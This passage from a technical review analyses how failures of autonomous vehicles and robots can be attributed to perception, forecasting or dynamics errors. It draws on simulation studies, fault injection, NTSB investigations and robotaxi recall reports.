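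If gusts or sensor noise vary between replays, each of the four cells becomes a crash probability. Suppose the vehicle crashes in 90% of unchanged replays, 30% with the true state, 40% with the true dynamics and 5% with both. Correcting the state alone removes 60 percentage points and correcting the dynamics alone removes 50. These sum to 110, but correcting both removes only 85. The Shapley values, 47.5 for perception and 37.5 for dynamics, add up to 85.

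In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) found the same double counting when tracing the failures of language-model agents. In a synthetic test where two steps jointly caused the failure, the estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, which sum to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah also warns that changing an early step redraws every later random step, so a harmless step can appear to matter. Using the same random numbers in every replay reduces this problem. The fault-injection toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) records the random seeds for every corrupted frame so that engineers can reproduce the same sensor fault.

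Correcting errors does not prevent every crash. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) studied braking on 155 simulated routes. It counts a collision as preventable only if it is not a side or rear impact and the true positions warranted braking at least v/6 + 0.4 seconds before contact, where v is the speed in metres per second (2.4 seconds at 12 m/s). Most collisions on these routes were not preventable by braking, so it would be wrong to blame them on perception just because the detector also made a mistake.

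Real robots rarely have a record of the exact true state. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the actual results of its reliability tests with the results each possible fault should produce. In the demonstration, a space robot also turns to collect evidence that helps distinguish sensor damage from a moving scene or degraded images.

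### Forecasts, delays and false objects

Wrongly predicting what another driver will do is a dynamics error. The transition kernel covers everything in the state, including other vehicles, so if a car is detected correctly but the planner wrongly predicts that it will stay still, the planner's kernel is wrong. Reports often classify such errors as perception or planning errors, or put them in a separate prediction category.

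Feng and colleagues describe a collision involving Baidu's Apollo driving software. A car was moving at 0.98 m/s, just below the 0.99 m/s threshold for treating an object as moving. So Apollo predicted that the car would stay where it was, and the vehicle Apollo was driving hit it. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 m/s prevented the collision.

The classification changes if the true state includes the other driver's intention. The second replay would then reveal that the driver was about to turn, and the same crash would be classified as a perception error. To avoid this, the replay should supply only what perfect sensors could have measured at the time, such as positions, speeds and indicator lights. If the vehicle failed to detect a flashing indicator, the bad forecast did start with an observation error.

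Position errors also carry over into forecasts. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) separates perception errors from prediction errors by shifting the other car's true future path by the current position error before comparing it with the forecast. If perception places the car 0.5 m too far left and the whole forecast is 0.5 m too far left, the method finds no prediction error. But the shift does not correct for a wrong speed. If perception reports 8 m/s for a car travelling at 10 m/s, a constant-speed forecast is 2 m short after one second, and the method counts this as a prediction error even though perception caused it.

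Delay can be both a perception error and a dynamics error. At 20 m/s, a position reading that is 0.1 seconds old is wrong by 2 m. Supplying the true position corrects this error, but so does including the delay in the model, because the planner can then add the missing 2 m. If the delay is in the steering, only the corrected model helps. A long delay can also cause a missing observation. In *FaultGene* (2026), a hardware test system for driving software, sensor messages that arrive too late for the perception model count as dropped frames.

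Detecting an object that isn't there is an observation error, but more than one part of the perception system may be at fault. Suppose a detector reports a nonexistent pedestrian in a single frame and the car brakes hard. Either a better detector or a tracker that waited for a second detection would have prevented this. The second replay shows that perception caused the braking, but not which part engineers should repair.

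False objects can matter more than missed ones. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gave the rule-based planner PDM-Closed different sets of tracked objects at 1,440 moments of recorded driving. Detector errors changed the measured safety of its plan at 45 of them. Removing detections that matched no recorded object reduced this number to 6. The test evaluated only single plans, so it does not show how many would have led to a crash.

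### Swapping modules in driving simulators

Module-swap tests apply the same idea to many drives. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) tests a learned planner that takes a list of nearby vehicles and the route ahead as input, so it can be given either the true objects from the CARLA simulator or objects detected by cameras and lidar. The paper also tests two planners that follow hand-written rules. Each planner receives a driving score out of 100, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

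| Planner | Information about other vehicles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| learned | true objects all around | 81.4 |
| learned | true objects, except those behind | 72.9 |
| learned | detected objects, none behind | 57.7 |
| rules | true objects and the other drivers' actions | 76.9 |
| rules | true objects, assumed to keep a constant speed | 38.0 |

Replacing the true objects with detected ones lowered the learned planner's score by about 24 points. The second row suggests that 8 or 9 of these points were lost from having no view behind the car, and the detector also had a narrower view to the sides. Worse forecasts lowered the rule-based planner's score by 39 points, even with every object perceived correctly. That planner mostly got stuck rather than crashing, and completed only 29% of the route on average. The two drops come from different planners, so they don't show that forecasting matters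 more than perception in general.

A planner can drive poorly even when it is given ground-truth data about the objects around it. The later planner in *PlanT 2.0* (2025) also receives this data, but its normalised driving score was only 28.6 on a harder set of CARLA routes.

The opposite swap keeps the perception and changes the planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests this swap on UniAD, a neural driving system that detects objects, forecasts their movements and plans a path. Sixteen conventional planners received UniAD's detections and forecasts in the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM. The best planner raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. It also completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's own planner had hit a car.

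The swap shows only that a different planner was enough to prevent these 31 crashes, which doesn't establish Look's conclusion that the planner, and not perception, caused them. Better perception might also have been enough, as in the example with the wall, and Look did not test UniAD's planner with the true objects. The swap doesn't show that perception caused the other 151 crashes either, because a still better planner might have avoided some of them. Look also counts forecasts as perception, which mixes observation errors with transition errors.

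### Injecting known faults

Fault injection starts with a successful drive and adds an error to see whether it causes a failure. Wang and colleagues took 100 such drives in Pylot, an open-source driving system, and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. Errors of up to 10% in the detected objects' bounding boxes caused failures in 3% of runs, and errors of up to 50% did so in 19%. Errors of up to 0.5 m caused failures in 17% of runs when added to forecasts and in 31% when added to the planned path. The planned path may be more sensitive because the vehicle follows it directly.

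Even large errors in one module were often harmless, but small ones can be serious. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) found errors that barely lower standard perception scores but still make the planner break driving rules. An investigator therefore cannot identify the cause of a crash by checking which module had the worst score.

Simulated crashes also often involve several errors. Wang and colleagues examined collisions found by two earlier testing tools, and more than one module was in error in 47 of 98 collisions from one tool and 190 of 265 from the other. Any rule that names a single cause would ignore some of these errors. But Wang and colleagues did not correct the errors one at a time, so some may not have contributed to the collisions.

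*ROCAS* identifies one module, the first whose messages differ from those in a similar drive without an accident. Feng and colleagues applied it to 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. If each accident is assigned the module found for its type, 89 fall under planning, 41 under prediction and 14 under perception. The cases came from earlier research on finding faults in driving software, so these proportions do not show how common each cause is on the road.

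Researchers can also check their attribution methods on crashes whose cause they know because they injected the fault. *ACAV* (2024) checked its causal analysis on 1,206 accident recordings with injected faults. It identified causal events in 103 of 110 other accident recordings from the Apollo driving system.

### Policies with no perceived state to replace

An end-to-end policy turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Its internal numbers do not correspond one by one to positions and speeds, so an engineer cannot replace a wrong position with the right one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that *ROCAS* can find the object that triggered such a policy's accident, but not the responsible module. UniAD does output a list of objects, but its learned planner reads the internal features used to produce that list, so correcting the list would not correct the features.

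Many reinforcement learning policies have no separate model of the dynamics to correct. Engineers can instead rerun the episode with clean sensor data, with the dynamics used in training, or with both. Kaufmann and colleagues compared policies in simulated drone races under these three kinds of condition and the fourth, in which neither is changed. If a robot failed on ice, for example, these replays show whether the policy would have failed without the ice, but not whether it could have succeeded on the ice if it had been given information about it.

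Another approach is to compare the policy with an expert that receives the true state. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a student policy with cameras, lidar and radar to imitate such an expert. In CARLA, the expert completed 96.6% of short routes without an infraction, and the student completed 86.8%. The student is also a different policy, so perception does not account for the whole gap. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the limits of imitation, such as not learning to recover after leaving the route. In an earlier experiment, they stopped the expert from reacting to things the student could not see, and the student's driving score on longer routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1 with the same sensors.

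Engineers can also change one input and hold the others fixed. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) kept the camera images the same and changed only the acceleration reported to a planner. This showed that the planner had learned to slow down when the acceleration indicated that the human driver was already braking, instead of responding to the scene. *LaWanle* (2026) compares UniAD's plans with the drivable area that UniAD itself detects. When UniAD's final collision-avoidance step moved a point of the plan by more than a metre, it took the plan off that area in 4.6% of cases and brought it back in 0.6%. Those departures are planning errors even if the detected area is wrong.

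*CorrectAD* (2025) uses a vision-language model to label the cause of a collision from video. The only labels are foreground, background and weather, so they cannot distinguish a missed car from a bad prediction or an unexpected skid.

For robots controlled by language models, researchers can supply the missing fact in words. In *LEAF* (2026), Opus 5.5 had to place cubes in a box with a nearly invisible lid. The gripper stopped about 2 cm too high, so an observation error looked like unexpected dynamics. A second agent, told only that the first attempt had failed, noticed the unexpected contact but blamed the wrong cause and adjusted the coordinates. A third agent received the record of the first attempt and the physical cause, but no instructions on how to move, and it handled the box differently. Giving the agent this hint is close to replaying the episode with the true state, except that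 the hint also identifies the one fact that matters, which a better camera would not do.

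## What records of vehicle and robot failures show

Few real failures leave a record detailed enough for the replay test in the previous section. The best records come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Most of the others are recall reports, called Part 573 reports, in which manufacturers must describe any safety defect they find to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, and the company writes its own explanation of what went wrong.

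### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data.

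| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
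| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system tracked the woman until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software had a short history to use, and it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane.

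The prediction "stationary" came from an observation error, because the woman's speed is part of the true state and the software no longer had it. The prediction that she would move "along the next lane" was a dynamics error, a wrong forecast of where a detected object would go. The false label contributed to both errors. A stable, correct label might have been enough to prevent the crash, since the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross if it kept the same label and measured her speed. Keeping the tracking history when the label changed might also have been enough, and Uber later changed the software to do this.

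A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before the crash would have left the car just enough room to stop, if it had reacted at once. Instead, the car predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 48 m from the point of impact. The software normally limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, and a car at this speed needs about 42 m to stop within those limits.

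When the software finally recognised the danger, the car was about 22 m away, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking in case of a false alarm. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m. The pause was a design choice rather than an observation or dynamics error, made because engineers expected the opposite kind of observation error, in which the software detects a danger that isn't there. Such errors also cause accidents. In 2024, according to NHTSA, a test vehicle from the robotaxi company Zoox braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit it from behind.

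Two simulations suggest that better software would have prevented the Tempe crash. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated its later software and told investigators that it would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Volvo assumed ideal sensors and also replaced Uber's forecasting and braking rules, and Uber had changed several parts of its system in the later version. Neither simulation therefore shows what would have happened if engineers had corrected only the observations or only the forecasts.

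The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. A database that listed only the official probable cause would therefore omit both errors in the table.

### San Francisco, after the first impact

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The engineering firm Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her.

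Carrier Management (2024) describes the worse error that came next. The woman fell so that the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, could detect little of her except her legs. The software lost track of her, and a wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. The car was supposed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, so it set off again and dragged her about 6 m.

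The record supports attributing the dragging to an observation error, though probably not the first impact. In the recall that followed, Cruise, as quoted by NHTSA, blamed its "Collision Detection Subsystem", which could make the car pull over when it should stay still. A more cautious rule might also have prevented the dragging, such as keeping the car still whenever it had just hit something and a nearby pedestrian had disappeared from view.

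Most of this account comes from an investigation that Cruise paid for. It hired Exponent for the technical analysis and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include GM as well as Cruise, and that its report reveals nothing about GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), who reconstructed the crash from the two reports, notes that Quinn Emanuel's, the longer one, is largely about who knew what and who told whom. The technical report is 86 pages long, with redactions.

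Without the later investigation, the public might have classified the crash as an unavoidable collision involving a robotaxi with accurate perception, since an account that ended at the first impact would have described it that way. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because, according to the state, the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

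### People who drop out of view

In both crashes the software had useful information about a person and then lost it. The same thing happened in two less serious cases.

In May 2025, an electric scooter ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco, and its rider fell beside the vehicle. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a vehicle that is stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s may stop detecting a person lying right next to it. The company recalled 270 vehicles.

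The other case led to one of two recalls that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed in November 2026. A Waymo vehicle followed a police officer's directions at a junction, but then something briefly obstructed the officer, and the vehicle was involved in a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished updating its software two weeks before filing the recall.

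A person rarely leaves a road within half a second, so an agent with memory should assume that someone it has just seen is still there. The belief sets described earlier work this way. The four cases are evidence that memory matters on real roads even when no adversary chooses what the sensors miss, but they don't show which kind of memory would have worked.

Memory cannot help when a vehicle first sees a person too late to avoid a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to the company's report to NHTSA. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. From the known facts, the vehicle may have seen the child as early as any sensor could. It may also be that the vehicle should have slowed down because of the other children, the crossing guard and the parked cars,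 which would be a failure to plan for what it could not see.

Smoke and glare can hide a whole scene from a vehicle's sensors. In June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi entered an active fire scene behind heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles and found no similar event in its records.

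Tesla's driver-assistance software raises the same issue on a much larger fleet. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the system sold as Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The NTSB had earlier investigated a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, and found that limitations in the vision software led a Tesla on Autopilot to steer out of its lane and into the space before a highway barrier. Drivers were responsible for supervising these systems, so the crashes also involve a person who did not intervene in time.

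### Correct sightings and wrong forecasts

Other recalls concern software that detected a vehicle but wrongly predicted its movement. In December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. Pickups rarely travel backwards, and a prediction based on the direction the pickup faced would be badly wrong.

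Zoox gives the clearest description of a forecasting error. In April 2025, one of its robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming, and plan its path on that basis. By the time the car stopped, it was too late to change the plan. Zoox's simulations indicated this would happen only above 40 mph.

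This is a dynamics error, and robust MDP methods suit it better than any other failure in these records. The robotaxi detected the car but relied on one forecast when at least two were plausible. With an uncertainty set that included both "continues" and "stops", a robust planner would have favoured a plan safe in either case, such as slowing down early. At lower speeds the robotaxi could apparently wait to see what the car did.

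Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 concerned vehicles that stopped correctly for buses with flashing red lights but set off again before the lights had gone out. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two parts of the software. A new method for predicting what other road users intended caused the software to classify the Waymo vehicle as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. An older rule then made the Waymo vehicle move out of the way.

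The older rule was already in the software, but Waymo says the problem appeared only with the August 2025 release, which changed the prediction method. This was a kind of accidental module swap, in which changing the forecasts while keeping the rule was apparently enough to produce the failure. The release may have contained other changes, however. Waymo's repair changed the rule so that staying still for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. In principle, either a better forecast or a better rule could have prevented these incidents.

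### Hazards that the car detected but did not avoid

In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) warns that entering such water can lead to a loss of control. As a temporary remedy, Waymo stopped its vehicles from driving at times and in places where fast roads had a high risk of flooding.

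Of the robotaxi cases here, the flood comes closest to a change in how the vehicle responds to its controls. But the filing doesn't make clear whether the vehicle underestimated the depth (an observation error), misjudged the effect of deep water (a dynamics error), or had no rule that made it stop (a planning error).

A Waymo vehicle hit a utility pole in Phoenix in May 2024. According to The Robot Report, the software had assigned the pole a "low damage score", and the map lacked the hard edge of the alley where the pole stood. The low score presumably made the planner treat a collision with the pole as less serious than it was. In an MDP, that is an error in the reward, which neither of the two worst-case problems covers. The missing edge is a false observation that came from a stored map instead of a sensor. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers both the software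 and the map.

In April 2026, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs at freeway construction zones without recognising them. In May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes in construction zones by driving between traffic cones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. So the Phoenix cases look like observation errors, while the Bay Area cases could be observation errors, planning errors or both.

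*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists a similar mixture of causes for 62 occasions in 2025 when Zoox vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily. They include mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and poor attempts to avoid blocking a junction. Only the first is clearly an observation error, and Zoox does not say how many crossings each cause produced.

### Repairs that did not end the problem

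A software update is a rough test of the company's explanation. If engineers remove the supposed cause and the failures continue, the explanation was probably incomplete.

Two of Waymo's explanations have done poorly on this test. Waymo finished its school bus update in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles because most of the known violations had happened after the update, Claims Journal reports. The construction zone update reached every driverless Waymo vehicle by the end of June 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo vehicles still entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. In a further incident, a Waymo vehicle briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic behind them.

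California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway trips across the country. At the end of November, it was still working on a lasting fix. The suspension keeps people safe but gives no information about the cause of the failures, because the cars no longer encounter closed freeway lanes.

The later failures do not prove that the first explanations were wrong. Waymo's fleet was growing, so its vehicles encountered more buses and roadworks, and the update may have prevented many incidents that nobody counted. A better test would compare failures per encounter before and after each update.

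### Adding up the recalls

The table sorts the twelve robotaxi problems above for which a company filed a recall and described the driving failure in some detail. It leaves out the Zoox recall for hard braking.

| What the available account blames | Failures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| a missing or wrong observation | collision mistaken for a side impact, fallen scooter rider, obstructed officer, smoke | 4 |
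| a wrong forecast of another vehicle | towed pickup, creeping car, school buses | 3 |
| the response to a detected hazard | flooded road | 1 |
| more than one of these, or the map | utility pole, construction zones, lane crossings | 3 |
| not yet clear | closed freeway lanes | 1 |

Observation errors and wrong forecasts are about equally common here, though another reader could easily move one or two cases between rows. Twelve recalls are too few to show which is more common in general. More strikingly, no account lists steering, brakes or tyres that behaved differently from the model as a cause. Almost all the dynamics errors concern other road users, whereas the theory and simulator experiments in earlier sections mostly changed the mass, friction or motors of the agent's own body.

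Part of this pattern may arise because these records are recalls of automated driving software. A fleet operator would normally repair a worn brake or a damaged tyre, and the carmaker would issue the recall for a defect in the underlying car.

The number of vehicles in a recall is also a poor measure of how often a failure happens, because a company recalls every vehicle that runs the software, even after a single event. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles over the towed pickup, 1,212 in May 2025 and 4,488 over the closed freeway lanes. The numbers rose mostly because its fleet grew.

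Event counts can overstate the number of independent failures, because vehicles with the same software fail in the same place. Waymo's construction zone filing lists 13 events, but they happened on three days, with seven on a single day in the Bay Area, so they are statistically closer to three observations than to 13.

The companies' own forms are often vague about causes. Part 573 reports have a separate field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty in its filings on school buses, flooding and construction zones, though it gave some explanation elsewhere. A detailed admission could help a company's competitors or people who sue it, so it has reason to be brief. It also has reason to describe a problem as narrow and already solved.

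### Crash counts and disengagements

Larger data sets exist, but they contain less about each failure. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in which its test vehicles were driving themselves. The NTSB gives the breakdown:

| What happened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind | 25 | 68% |
| another vehicle sideswiped the test vehicle | 8 | 22% |
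| the test vehicle hit something | 2 | 5% |
| a passing pedestrian vandalised the test vehicle | 2 | 5% |

The categories describe who hit whom and don't record what the software saw or predicted, so they don't show that the software was at fault in at most 5% of these cases. If a test vehicle brakes for an object that isn't there and the car behind runs into it, the event goes into the first row. The software may also not have been at fault in one of the two cases in the third row, because the operator had taken control to avoid an oncoming car and then steered into a parked one.

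NHTSA has collected crash reports from all companies with automated vehicles since 2021, under a rule called the Standing General Order. The report forms have fields for details such as speed, weather, damage and injuries, but none for comparing what the software perceived with what was really there. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their description of the crash confidential.

Crash reports also leave out failures that end without a collision. Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus cases behind its recall, or in the 11 closed-lane events. It knew of 12 citations for passing school buses between 25 September and 14 November 2025. According to NHTSA, its vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The number of violations must be higher, because the first one that Waymo identified did not lead to a citation.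 When NHTSA opened its investigation, it used the same mileage to argue that earlier incidents of this kind were likely.

Disengagement reports cover many more events. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report each time the automated system fails or a test driver has to take over for safety. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements from 144 vehicles that had driven about 1.1 million miles. It attributed about 44% to perception, about 20% to planning and control, and most of the rest to problems with the computing system, such as hardware and software faults.

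These percentages don't reliably show which error causes more failures, because the labels behind them are weak. Each company wrote its own short descriptions, and Banerjee and colleagues used a program to sort them by their wording. Two companies could describe the same event differently, one as "failed to detect the cyclist" and the other as "took an unsafe path". The company also judges whether safety required the driver to take over. Journalists and investors compared companies by their disengagement rates, which gave each company an incentive to count fewer disengagements. And even when a person intervened, the car might not have crashed otherwise.

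The vehicles in that study are also about a decade old. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if the figure is right, it does not show whether perception or forecasting causes the remaining crashes.

### How large the errors were

In these accounts, the systems failed to detect a person or a road closure, or classified a frontal impact as a side impact. None of the accounts describes a small measurement error, such as a lane position off by 0.2 m. The usual perturbation set includes the errors that did occur only if its size ε is very large.

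A designer could enlarge the perturbation set to include observations in which people are missing. But if the adversary can hide any person at any time, every road might contain an invisible pedestrian, and the only safe policy is never to move. The set needs tighter limits. For example, the designer could let the adversary hide a person only after the car has detected them, and only for a few seconds. A car with memory could then remember the person and wait, and a certificate for that set would be relevant to the cases of the scooter rider and the police officer.

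The Tempe crash is a possible exception. The label changed several times within about a second, while the woman walked at an ordinary pace. This suggests that small differences between successive sensor readings were enough to change the label. Training against small perturbations is meant to reduce this kind of sensitivity. The NTSB did not test how much the raw readings had to change to alter the label.

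It is also uncertain how far these records apply to reinforcement learning. The Tempe system chose its paths and braking by explicit rules. The recall filings describe how a vehicle behaved, not how the company trained it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might handle an undetected pedestrian better if it had trained on many such misses in simulation, or worse if its simulator had reported every pedestrian correctly.

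### Robots that break down and fall

The evidence on ground robots and humanoids comes from research teams and a competition, not from a regulator. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles used in search and rescue or by the military. The studies covered 15 models, most of them remote-controlled. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures.

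The main cause of failure varied between studies. In one, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or let it handle objects, such as motors, tracks and grippers. In another, 54% were in the control system, which includes the onboard computer and the operator's controls. Carlson and Murphy also mention poor wireless range and too little bandwidth for the video that operators relied on.

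A broken track is a dynamics error because the robot no longer moves as its model predicts. It is a much larger change than the adjustments to mass or friction in most simulator experiments. An interrupted video link is an observation error, but it is a human who loses the view, not a learned policy. These studies therefore show that physical breakdowns were common, but they do not show whether a learned policy would fail more often from dynamics errors or observation errors.

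Humanoid robots fell repeatedly at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, where they had to drive a vehicle, open a door, use a drill, cross rubble and climb stairs. Human operators guided them over an unreliable connection. Atkeson and colleagues, who took part, concluded that the operators were responsible for much of the robots' good performance and many of their failures. If an operator sends the wrong command, a robot can fall even though its sensors and its model of its own body are accurate, and on video that fall would look the same as a fall caused by a slipping foot.

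The earlier hardware experiments with the walking robot ANYmal and the robot hand give better evidence about learned policies. But researchers chose what to leave out of training, so the results do not show how often each cause makes a well-prepared robot fail in use.

There are physical reasons to expect cars and legged robots to fail differently. A car on a dry road responds to steering and braking in much the same way every day, and its main difficulty is dealing with the people around it, who make their own decisions. A walking robot makes and breaks contact with the ground at every step, so a small delay in a motor or a soft patch of ground can make it fall within a second. In six of the twelve robotaxi recalls in the table, the software misjudged the presence, signals or movement of a person or vehicle, which fits this account of driving.

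The comparison is still weak because the two sets of records cover different kinds of failure. Robotaxi software recalls do not include flat tyres, while a broken track on a rescue robot counts as a failure of the robot. Most of Carlson and Murphy's vehicles had tracks or wheels, so their failures are also not evidence about legged robots. To compare legged robots and robotaxis fairly, operators of legged robots would have to log, for each fall, the robot's estimated position, its true position and the movement its model had predicted. Robotaxi companies would have to publish the same three items for each incident.
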